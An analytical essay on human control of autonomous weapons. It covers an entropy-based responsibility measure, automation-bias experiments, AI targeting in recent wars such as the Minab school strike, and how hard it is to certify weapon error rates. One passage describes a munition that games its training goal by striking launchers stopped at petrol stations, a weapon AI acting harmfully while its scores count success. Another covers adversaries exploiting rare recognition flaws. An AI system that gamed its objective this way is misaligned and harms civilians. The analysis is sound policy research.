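Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure the difference. Their measure uses entropy, which in information theory means the amount of uncertainty about an outcome. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0. For a program that labels objects and an operator who decides whether to attack them, the human share is:

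Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

- Z is the outcome, meaning whether the weapon attacks an object or not.
- Y is the program's label for that object, "target" or "not a target".
- H(Z) is the entropy of the outcome before anyone knows the label. To calculate it, multiply the probability of each outcome by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, add the results, and reverse the sign.
- H(Z | Y) is the average entropy of the outcome that remains once the label is known.
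- Resp(Z) is the human share of responsibility, from 0 to 1.

If the label tells an observer exactly what will happen, no uncertainty remains and the human share is 0. If the label tells the observer nothing, the share is 1. (In more complicated systems, Y stands for everything the machine has sensed, worked out and recommended.)

Suppose a program examines 100 vehicles and labels 50 of them as rocket launchers. The operator rejects 5 of those 50 and orders attacks on 5 of the others, so the weapon attacks 50 vehicles. Before the labels are known, each vehicle has a 50 per cent chance of being attacked, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once a vehicle's label is known, there is a 90 per cent chance that the operator will follow it. The remaining entropy is −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The human share is therefore 0.47 / 1 = 0.47, although the operator overruled the program on only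 10 of the 100 vehicles.

Other operators would get different results from the same labels:

| Operator | Attacks on the 50 labelled launchers | Attacks on the other 50 | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every label without looking | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Checks every vehicle and always agrees | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrules 10 labels | 45 | 5 | 0.47 |
| Decides by tossing a coin | 25 | 25 | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 | 50 | 0 |

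These results show that the measure gives a careful operator and a lazy one the same score if both agree with the program. The operator who tosses a coin, ignoring all the evidence, gets the highest score, and the one who reverses every decision the program makes gets zero. The measure shows how far the outcome varies independently of the program, which is only part of what people mean by control.

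Douer and Meyer used the measure to study a simplified autonomous weapon. They assumed that one object in five was a target, and that the operator and the program each had separate information about every object. They also assumed that the operator was perfectly rational, knew how good the program was, and relied on it accordingly. The human share fell below 20 per cent when the program was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and was close to 0 when the program was more than three times as good. When the two were equally good, the human share ranged from about 40 to 80 per cent, and was higher when both were poor.

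The operator's share also rose when the operator's weighting of mistakes differed greatly from the program's. Even if the program was three times as good at spotting targets, an operator who gave much more weight to avoiding false attacks would often go against its advice, which could raise the operator's share to 40 to 50 per cent.

Douer and Meyer conclude that merely demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Commanders may hold an operator responsible for an outcome that the operator hardly influenced. The warning is useful, but the measure of human influence would make a bad legal standard, because an army could meet a required human share of 50 per cent by installing worse software.

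The model also leaves out time, so it gives an operator who must approve an attack the same share as one who can only stop it. Amoroso and Tamburrini treat that as the difference between levels 3 and 4, and it matters a great deal when the operator has two seconds to act. The model assumes that the system is stable, although engineers update software and operators get tired. It also averages over many decisions, so it doesn't show who was responsible for a particular strike.

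Douer and Meyer also measure only causal responsibility, not moral or legal blame. In their example, they consider only the operator's decisions, so a commander who confined the weapon to an empty desert gets no share of the responsibility, even though he may have done more to protect civilians than anyone watching the screen.

### Control before launch, and control by many people

Several writers argue that people can control a weapon through decisions they make long before it attacks. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood 2025) argues that people can use such systems to extend their own will, and so keep both control and responsibility. One way to do this is to set limits in advance. A commander who fires missiles at a particular line of tanks has decided what they should destroy, leaving only the details to the missiles. The six-hour search of the town is harder to describe this way.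 If a lorry arrives in the fifth hour, the commander has never seen it and has decided nothing about it beyond a general description.

Trabucco, in the Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?*, wants experts to trace the human judgement built into a weapon throughout its life. An engineer who limits a munition's flight to twenty minutes restricts every commander who uses it. But the engineer doesn't know which town the munition will fly over or who will be in the street.

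A 2018 article on the ICRC's blog similarly argues that abstract concepts of control are of little use if they ignore how armies operate. In an attack, some people gather intelligence, others choose targets and weapons, and someone else gives the order, so looking only at the last person to touch a button misses most of the process. Research summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute treats human control as emerging from a whole team of people and machines, with different people exercising it at different times.

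Boulanin and colleagues accept that control is spread out in this way, but insist that early decisions cannot replace control when the weapon is used. The law requires judgements about a specific attack, which only people who know the circumstances can make. Boulanin and colleagues also worry that dividing control among several people may weaken it. In Trabucco's story of the drone that fired before its operators had decided, the designers, the planner and the operators each controlled something, but nobody decided whether that strike should go ahead.

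Spreading control can also take a lot of people. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to run a group of unmanned vehicles safely: one for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one extra safety officer. A drone with one payload would need three people, and ten such drones would need 21. An army that adopts swarms to save on staff is unlikely to follow this formula.

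Another suggestion is to ask for "meaningful human command" instead of control. A general gives orders, sets limits and answers for the result without controlling each soldier's movements. The phrase suits weapons that operate out of contact, and it puts responsibility on someone with real authority. Kwik's framework similarly centres on whoever decides to deploy the weapon.

However, command normally works because subordinates understand what their commander wants. A lieutenant who finds a school where the map shows a barracks can hold fire and report back. A munition can do so only if its designers expected that kind of mistake and built in a way to detect it. Talk of command also makes it easier to see the weapon as a subordinate that shares the blame, which is why Roff and Moyes insist on treating it as a tool. A duty of command would therefore need the same detailed limits on time, area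 and targets as a duty of control.

### When strength in one respect makes up for weakness in another

All these schemes let some kinds of control compensate for others. This often makes sense for safety, because the number of mistakes depends on how many civilians a weapon encounters and how often it mistakes them for targets.

Suppose the launcher-hunting munition mistakes 5 of every 100 civilian boats or lorries for launchers. At sea, one fishing boat misses the warning and strays into the area on every fifth flight, so the munition averages 0.01 mistaken strikes per flight. In the town, it examines 400 civilian lorries in six hours and makes 20 mistaken strikes, if it has enough warheads. To be as safe over the town as over the sea, it could mistake only 1 lorry in 40,000, an error rate 2,000 times lower. More accurate target recognition can in principle make up for a crowded area, but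 the improvement required may be far beyond what engineers can achieve or testers can confirm.

Some kinds of control can't replace each other because they only work together. An operator needs both a video feed to see the target and a button to stop the attack, and either one is useless without the other, however good it is. If reviewers added up points for each, a weapon with an excellent button and no video might score as well as one with decent versions of both.

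Kwik argues that a commander who doesn't fully understand a weapon can compensate by restricting it more tightly. This works for crude restrictions, since nobody needs to understand a munition's software to know that it will kill fewer civilians in an empty desert. But Kwik's framework rightly puts awareness before context control, because a commander who doesn't know that rain confuses the camera won't think to keep the munition on the ground when it rains.

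Kwik also quotes van den Boogaard and Roorda, who say that full freedom to decide whether to use a weapon can fully compensate for not understanding its effects. That is true if the commander decides against using it, but having the choice doesn't make the weapon any easier to predict if the commander does use it. In an earlier article, Kwik and Tom van Engers were stricter, arguing that there is no lawful way to use a weapon that is too opaque for its commander to understand. On that view, commanders need a minimum of understanding that restrictions can't replace.

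Compensation is least convincing when control serves a purpose other than safety. If a human must decide to take a life, using the weapon in an empty sea doesn't replace that decision. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept this. They require accountability and moral choice at every level of human involvement, so a commander can't make up for a lack of accountability with greater safety.

### Why a scale needs a cut-off

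A scale of human control can rank two uses of a weapon by how much control each involves, but without a threshold it can't determine whether either use is forbidden. Speed is also a matter of degree, and the police can't fine a driver for speeding without a speed limit. That limit can vary with the setting, from low outside a school to high on a motorway.

Scoring a weapon on each factor in Cook's test wouldn't show which rule reviewers should use to approve it. Suppose they score each factor from 0 to 10, where 10 is best. Over the sea, the munition gets 8 for time, 9 for geography and 5 for discernment, a total of 22. Over the town, it gets 2, 1 and 5, a total of 8. A better camera then raises its discernment to 10 and its total over the town to 13. The army could use the improved munition there if the pass mark were 12, but not if it were 15. If reviewers also required at least 3 for every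 factor, the munition would fail over the town whatever the pass mark was.

Cook gives no numbers or weights, and concedes that the test would leave a large grey area for states to exploit. Cook replies that courts already apply standards, including proportionality, that balance several factors. That is a fair answer for a court, whose ruling settles the case. But an army's own reviewer, under pressure to approve a weapon, could always give a little more weight to whichever factor the weapon does well on.

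States could make some use of a scale of control that has no cut-off. They could require commanders to exercise as much control as is feasible, much as the duty of precaution requires feasible steps to spare civilians. This rule would forbid using an unsupervised munition when a supervised one was available and would do the job. But if the enemy jammed every radio link, the unsupervised munition might offer the most control feasible, and the rule would then permit its use over a town. Hua would add that more control isn't always safer. States could also require approval from more senior officials as human control decreases, but senior officials may still approve a bad weapon.

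Amoroso and Tamburrini avoid this difficulty because their scheme has built-in cut-offs. It prohibits level 5, reserves level 4 for defence against objects, and applies levels 1 and 2 to everything that states haven't discussed. An inspector would not have to score anything to check whether a munition needs a person's approval before it attacks. In effect, they replace one threshold for all weapons with several thresholds for different weapons and uses.

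This brings them close to Article 36. Their scheme handles the difference between Phalanx and a munition over a town better than a single minimum does, but it gives states more to negotiate. Each exception needs its own definition of "defensive" or of a place without civilians, and a state could use each definition to protect a weapon it already owns.

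## Whether human supervision lowers the risk

Most proposals for human control assume that a person will stop some of a weapon's bad attacks. To find out how many, an army would have to compare a weapon working alone with the same weapon under supervision. Most research instead compares people who have a machine's advice with people who don't. The difference matters because a machine's advice can make people worse at a task even if they still catch some of the machine's mistakes.

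### How a supervisor can help or fail

A human supervisor may know something that the weapon's sensors can't detect. If a munition misidentifies a lorry as a rocket launcher, the supervisor may remember that an aid convoy is due on that road. People can also doubt what they see and wait for a better look, or refuse an attack that seems wrong even though it meets every formal condition.

Supervision can fail through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people act on bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. It cites a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied.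 An operator who has approved 500 correct matches has little reason to check the next one carefully, so making a weapon more accurate may make its supervisor less likely to catch the errors that remain.

Operators can also have too much to do. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* describes a fighter pilot whose drone supplies a list of targets during combat. In the rush, the pilot might not notice that one of them is a civilian aircraft. According to ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, operators who are short of time suppress doubt, look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and ignore gaps in the evidence. Operators who rarely identify targets themselves may also lose the skill to notice a program's mistakes.

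### What volunteers do with bad advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to direct simulated drone strikes. In each of 12 rounds, volunteers saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the volunteer had to say from memory which mark it had carried. A robot gave its own answer, and the volunteer answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded the volunteers beforehand that mistakes could kill children, but did not tell them that the robot's answers were random.

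When the robot disagreed with them, the 135 volunteers in the first experiment changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time, and the 423 in the second did so 67.3 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent in the second. A humanlike robot made little difference, since volunteers changed their identification in 65.1 per cent of disagreements even when the machine only displayed its answer in a text box.

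Although these volunteers would have done better without the robot, they still outperformed it. Their first answers were usually right, so a robot that disagreed at random was usually wrong. If they had always deferred to it, they would have been right in only about 28 per cent of disagreements in the first experiment and 35 per cent in the second.

In a much larger experiment, Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then usually received advice, which might be wrong, from what they were told was an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

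People with a middling level of knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience and 16 per cent for those with the most. These figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance on AI more than error.

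Participants who were worse at the task were also more likely to change their answers after AI advice. Those who had got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect practice scores. If operators lose their skill at identifying targets, they may therefore depend more on the machine they are supposed to check.

### Cadets and radiologists

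Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the program's advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians.

Both totals seem to include rounds in which the advice was right. In rounds with wrong advice, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Some cadets had chosen the same wrong answer before they saw the advice, so they did not catch the mistake in all of the remaining rounds.

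The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and treats this as evidence of "algorithm aversion", or unjustified distrust of a program. That figure is probably far too high. The researchers defined following advice as switching to it and, judging by the number of rounds, seem to have counted people whose first answer was already correct as having rejected the advice.

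The cadets' lower rate of error is encouraging, but the study can't show that military training caused it. Cadets scored 77 per cent in practice and the civilians 52 per cent, about the same as guessing. The civilians had also taken the test three years earlier, before chatbots became common. The cadets did respond sensibly to evidence about their adviser, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested. That description made almost no difference to how often the civilians changed theirs.

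Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

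These results are usually, and rightly, read as a warning about automation bias. But the program alone would have got all 12 of those mammograms wrong. Very experienced radiologists corrected nearly half of its mistakes, and inexperienced ones about a fifth.

### From the laboratory to a crew

None of these percentages can be assumed to hold for a trained weapons crew. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats. Their robot was no more accurate than chance, while an army would presumably buy a system that is usually right. Real crews have radios, maps, colleagues and rules of engagement, but they are also tired and frightened, and a superior may want a quick answer. Still, the experiments show that intelligent people who take a task seriously will often give up a correct answer because a machine disagrees.

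Tiredness may make this worse. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested software that points out possible undersea threats. The software did not help alert participants find more threats, but detection with it did not decline when they were tired. Tired participants became more confident in their false alarms, so an operator's confidence late in a shift is a poor guide to whether a target is real.

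People may resist a machine more on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often doubted that a program could understand morality, and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But people don't always notice when they defer to a machine. A soldier who distrusts a machine's moral advice may also still accept its identification of a target, even when it misidentifies a lorry as a rocket launcher.

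### Software that suggests targets

Most of the evidence from recent wars concerns software that suggests targets, rather than weapons that attack on their own. The United States used one such decision-support program, the Maven Smart System, in its 2026 war against Iran. It helped identify priority targets and choose weapons to attack them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). A strike happens only if someone acts on Maven's suggestions, so people should have a better chance of catching its mistakes than the supervisor of a weapon that fires unless stopped.

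The pace in Iran left less room for that. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Former officials suggested that the people behind the software may have been unable to keep up.

The totals alone don't show how long anyone spent on a target, because that also depends on how many people reviewed the targets and how many they had approved before the war. Kahn and colleagues report that an American army corps using Maven before 2026 needed 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people divided 1,000 targets among themselves and each worked 12 hours, they could spend about 14 minutes on each target. Working the same hours, 2,000 people could spend 24 person-hours on each.

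On the first day of the war, 28 February, an American strike hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) put the dead at 175 or more and attributed the strike to a US "targeting error". A UN mission later reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The same article cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school as a target.

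The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, says the inquiry blamed outdated intelligence, satellite images not updated in time, and excessive trust in AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others who said people were at fault. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed a person had made the final decision. Both views are consistent with Bloomberg's report, since trusting software too much is a human failing. If Petraeus is right, the strike had the human approval that many proposals would require, and that approval did not prevent the deaths. More time might not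 have helped either if the person approving the strike had the same outdated information as the software.

A 2019 strike in Syria shows another way for human approval to fail. During the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven's software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the three men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two died and the third lost his right arm. The US military rejected the survivor's claim that it had harmed civilians.

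In that case, the software may have correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake would then have been the human judgement about who was inside. Shabibi also found no evidence that early AI targeting reduced civilian harm in Somalia, but the United States keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so outsiders can't separate its effect from that of other changes.

### Gaza and Ukraine

Early reports from Gaza said that Israeli operators had only seconds to review each target that a program called Lavender suggested. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong. Citing a 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, they say the real issue was how much uncertainty Israeli commanders would accept when identifying targets. They make this point only in a footnote, which doesn't establish how long the reviews took.

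If they are right, giving operators more time would have solved little. Suppose a commander accepts as a target any suspect the program rates as 70 per cent likely to be a fighter. An operator could spend an hour confirming the rating and still approve the strike, with a 30 per cent chance that the person is a civilian. Protecting civilians here depends mainly on the limit the commander sets. Modern War Institute contributor Lena Trabucco would count setting that limit as human control exercised before the attack.

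Evidence from Ukraine gives a better reason to keep people involved. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's claim that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Every Ukrainian drone company that Livingstone's outlet interviewed said a person makes the final decision to strike. Both points rest on manufacturers' statements rather than strike records.

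Livingstone also cites Pentagon data published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. Newer software may do better. The figures also don't measure how accurate analysts are after seeing Maven's answer, which the experiments on automation bias give reason to worry about.

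### Weapons that fire unless someone stops them

A supervised autonomous weapon goes ahead with an attack unless a human intervenes. ICRAC objects that this undermines the law's presumptions in favour of protecting civilians. This arrangement also makes errors of omission the main danger, and Kahn and colleagues' experiment could not measure those errors.

In the 2003 Iraq war, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. ICRAC blames the demand that crews veto an attack quickly. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and continued because crews' established practice favoured the automated settings. The crews did not prevent the shootings, but a Patriot with no crew would have had the same faulty identification system.

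People can also overrule a machine that is right. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Human control can raise the risk when a defence must react quickly. Suppose a ship's system detects 1,000 threats, of which 990 are missiles and 10 are airliners. With seconds to decide, the crew saves 4 airliners by stopping mistaken shots, but also wrongly stops 1 per cent of the shots at missiles, letting about 10 through. By contrast, an operator who wrongly rejects a launcher found by a munition searching for lorries usually loses only a target. Hua extends the objection to human control to weapons that learn. Cummings, in Technology and Society, would use certification to decide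 when people can supervise less.

Defenders of supervision reply that human and machine errors differ in kind and scale. People do make terrible mistakes. Lawfare lists a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and one in 2021 that killed 10 civilians, seven of them children. But a software flaw is present in every copy of a weapon and may cause the same error until somebody notices, so a crew too slow to prevent the first mistaken shot might still prevent later ones.

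This is a good argument for letting people shut a system down, but not for making them approve every shot. The argument has limits, since the first Patriot shooting didn't prevent the second. Human errors can spread too, because one wrong entry in a targeting database may mislead everyone who consults it.

### Making people check

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) proposes replacing "meaningful" human control with "mindful" control. The operator would have to be present, conscious and undistracted, and aware of any fatigue, bias or gaps in their information. A switch that nobody ever touches would not be enough. Investigators could apply the same standard after an accident by asking whether the operator had uncritically trusted or blindly dismissed the machine.

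Holland Michel calls this standard measurable but doesn't say how to measure it. An operator can watch a screen closely and still believe a false label. The more practical suggestion is cognitive forcing, which means designing an interface that makes people think before they decide. For example, the interface could block an operator's approval until the operator has checked other sources for civilians near the target.

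To reduce overtrust, Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which this kind of design, called cognitive forcing, reduced overtrust, but the task was planning healthy meals. Holland Michel reports no test of such measures on weapons. A 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify a program's output independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

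Checking a target against a second source helps only if that source is independent of the first. After Minab, some targeting experts proposed automatically comparing targets with public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review, The Decoder reports. That might catch a school that a military database lists as a barracks. US Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). If the AI relies on the same outdated records, it will repeat their mistakes.

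Such checks need not take much staff time. Spending five extra minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take about 83 hours of work, or one 12-hour shift for seven people. A Patriot crew with less than ten seconds can't do this, so its safeguards have to come earlier, in decisions about when to switch the system on and what it may shoot at.

### How much credit to give a supervisor

The evidence suggests that human supervision is a useful but unreliable safeguard. It is most likely to reduce mistaken attacks when operators have enough time and skill, have information the machine lacks, and must approve an attack before it happens. It is least likely to help when they have only seconds to veto an attack and must rely on the machine's information to decide.

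No published experiment described here compares a real weapon operating alone with the same weapon supervised by a trained crew. Armies could approximate that comparison in exercises by planting false targets among real ones without telling the crew. They would need to record how many mistaken attacks the crew stopped, how many correct ones it blocked, and how both numbers changed with fatigue and workload. Until an army has done this, Blanchard and colleagues' rule for weak evidence should apply to the supervisor as well as the weapon, so a claim that the operator will halve the risk shouldn't be a reason to give the weapon a lower rating.

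## Whether the risk of an autonomous weapon can be measured

An army that ran such an exercise would learn how its weapon and crew behaved on one range in one week, but it would still have to predict how they would behave in the next battle. The certificate Cummings wants, which says that a weapon identifies targets better than people do, is a prediction of this kind, and so is the likelihood that Blanchard and colleagues enter in their risk matrix. Replacing certificates with risk scores therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to use test results to estimate a likelihood for a place where nobody has tested the weapon.

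### What a clean test record shows

Suppose testers drive civilian vehicles past the tank-hunting munition, and it never mistakes one for a tank. Its true error rate could still be well above zero. If the munition mistakes a fraction p of all civilian vehicles, and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through n trials without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of p that would make a clean record less than 5 per cent likely. The highest rate they can't rule out is given by:

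(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

(The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small.)

If a munition is tested on 300 vehicles and makes no mistakes, its error rate could still be 1 in 100. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 vehicles with no mistakes, or about 4,700 with one. To be as safe over the town as over the sea, the launcher-hunting munition in an earlier example could mistake at most 1 lorry in 40,000 for a launcher. Showing that would take about 120,000 lorries with no mistakes.

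A fair test needs many more trials than the minimum, because insisting on a clean record also rejects good weapons. If the limit is 5 mistakes per 1,000 civilian vehicles, 600 vehicles without a mistake are enough to pass. But version 1 of the tank-hunting munition, which makes only 2 mistakes per 1,000, has just a 30 per cent chance of passing. Testers who used 3,000 vehicles could allow up to 8 mistakes. Version 1 would then pass about 85 per cent of the time, and a munition exactly at the limit only about 4 per cent.

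Firing 3,000 munitions to measure the error rate is impractical, but engineers can cheaply run 3,000 recorded images through the software. Those images are not necessarily 3,000 independent trials, however. If they come from 30 flights, and the light and weather on each flight largely determine whether the software makes mistakes, the testers have something closer to 30 trials. Even if the software makes no mistakes, they can't rule out an error rate of about 1 in 10.

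### What changes in war

The US Defense Department defines reliability as the probability that a system will work without failure over a given interval "under specified conditions", according to a presentation from the University of Alabama in Huntsville (2025). Testers can specify those conditions on a test range, but conditions in a war depend on the weather, the enemy and whoever is on the road.

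Machine learning is especially sensitive to such changes. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that traditional methods assume the situations a program meets in use will follow the same statistical pattern as those in its training. The methods break down when the pattern changes, as it "inevitably does in real applications". The 3/n bound depends on the same assumption. It applies only to vehicles and surroundings like those in the test, so it doesn't apply in a country where farmers drive different tractors.

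More data helps only if it is varied. The company Enabled Intelligence is set to train targeting software on 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine, according to Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. All the footage comes from one war, so the software might do well against Russian armour in open fields but badly in a crowded Asian port, much as Maven was of little use in Ukraine after its earlier training in the Middle East.

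Even a very capable AI model may answer a question correctly once and get it wrong when someone repeats or rewords it, so accuracy on a single try can overstate how consistent the model is.

The risk is even harder to measure when an enemy deliberately looks for rare mistakes. Suppose that a certain pattern of paint makes the munition misidentify a lorry as a tank, and that 1 civilian lorry in 50,000 happens to have it. A test with 3,000 lorries has about a 94 per cent chance of never including one. But an enemy who discovers the pattern could paint it on a hundred lorries to draw fire away from real tanks. The munition would attack nearly all of them, so its error rate would jump even though its software hadn't changed.

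Testers should play the enemy and search for such tricks, but this gives them a list of known weaknesses rather than a failure rate, and they can't tell how many tricks they missed.

### When every copy fails at once

Copies of the same software don't fail independently, though risk estimates often treat each weapon's failure as a separate accident. An army might launch 1,000 identical munitions a day, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking a civilian vehicle. If the failures were independent, the army should expect about one such attack a day and would almost never see ten in a day.

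Now suppose the munitions all fail when low sun reflects off wet roofs in a particular way, which happens on one day in 1,000, and never fail otherwise. The average is still one mistaken attack a day, but over 1,000 days, all 1,000 mistaken attacks come on a single day.

Testing is far less informative in the second case, because its value depends on how many different days it covers. An army that launched 3,000 munitions over three days would have only about a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing the failure, yet its clean record would seem to show an error rate below 1 in 1,000. To reach the same confidence about the dangerous day, it would need to test on 3,000 different days, which would take more than eight years.

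Real failures will usually fall between these extremes, since the munitions won't all meet the same conditions. An army could also weaken the link between failures by requiring two separately developed programs to agree on a target. If each program makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 times, independently of the other, both will make it only once in a million. But two companies that train their programs on the same footage from Ukraine may well produce programs that make the same mistakes.

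### Reliability, predictability and understanding

A failure rate describes only how reliable a weapon is. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define predictability as how well one can answer "what will an AI system do?", which covers right results as well as wrong ones. Reliability and predictability both differ from the operator's understanding, which may vary between two people who use the same weapon. Hua similarly separates the difficulty of predicting how a program will handle new input from the difficulty of explaining a decision afterwards.

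Suppose one munition attacks 10 civilian vehicles in every 1,000, all of them lorries with a crane on the back, and another attacks 4 in every 1,000, with no known pattern. The first is less reliable but more predictable. A commander who knows about the cranes can avoid most of the first munition's mistakes by keeping it away from building sites and ports. Without that knowledge, the commander gets no benefit from its predictability and would be better off with the second munition.

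*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. That rule needs a limit when applied to weapons, since a munition that attacked every bus would be predictable. But the argument does give testers a good reason to publish where a weapon's mistakes occur as well as how many there are.

### The predictability problem

Taddeo and colleagues give two reasons why people can't fully predict what an AI system will do. So many people and steps go into designing, developing and deploying one that nobody can account for every possible source of error. Even a system without errors may produce "formally correct (but unwanted)" results that nobody could have foreseen when it was deployed.

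The second reason, more troubling for testers, is that a weapon can harm civilians without ever hitting the wrong target. Suppose engineers train a munition to destroy as many rocket launchers as possible, and it learns to wait until a launcher stops moving, because stationary targets are easier to hit. Launchers often stop at petrol stations. Every attack would hit a launcher and count as a success in the test results, and the error rate would not include harm to the people queuing for fuel.

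Blanchard and colleagues note that mathematicians have been proving limits on the prediction of artificial systems since the 1950s. These proofs still allow engineers to check a particular, simple program thoroughly, but learned software is harder to check. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain that the classical way to assure a dangerous computer system requires a nearly complete understanding of how its critical components behave, which people consider infeasible for machine learning. In a munition, for example, engineers may be able to check the shutdown timer far more completely than the program that recognises tanks.

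UNIDIR's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020) asked how predictable and understandable an AI weapon should be in a given use, and how anyone could ensure this. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced the study, acknowledged that it was unclear how to measure or enforce thresholds for predictability and understandability. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons needs such a threshold, and so does any risk score meant to replace the ban. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still warned that poor, scarce or biased data could make military AI behave unpredictably and even lead to violations of international law.

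Taddeo and colleagues recommend assessing people and machines as a team, which makes sense because a crew's behaviour changes so much with the machine's advice. They would also adapt a principle from British safety regulation that requires an operator to keep risk "as low as reasonably practical", and they would allow less risk where decisions have graver consequences. The principle is useful when estimates of risk are poor, because engineers can often tell that a smaller search area makes a munition safer without knowing how dangerous it was to begin with. But they need an estimate to judge whether the remaining risk is low enough. Taddeo and colleagues accept that their framework would not be sufficient by itself.

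### What armies and manufacturers publish

Very little public data could support even a rough estimate of a particular weapon's risk. The president of Shield AI, an American defence company, has said that munitions using its software hit their targets at least 75 per cent of the time in real conflicts, according to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*. The figure is hard to interpret without the number of launches. If it came from 15 hits in 20 launches, the true rate could be anywhere between about 51 and 91 per cent. More importantly, a hit rate doesn't show whether the munitions that missed landed in empty fields or struck somebody's car.

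Other reports describe single successes. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone picked its own target and bombed it, relying on a map that people had drawn. The demonstration shows that the drone can do this, but it is almost no evidence of how often the drone would fail, because one success in one trial is compatible with a failure rate as high as 95 per cent.

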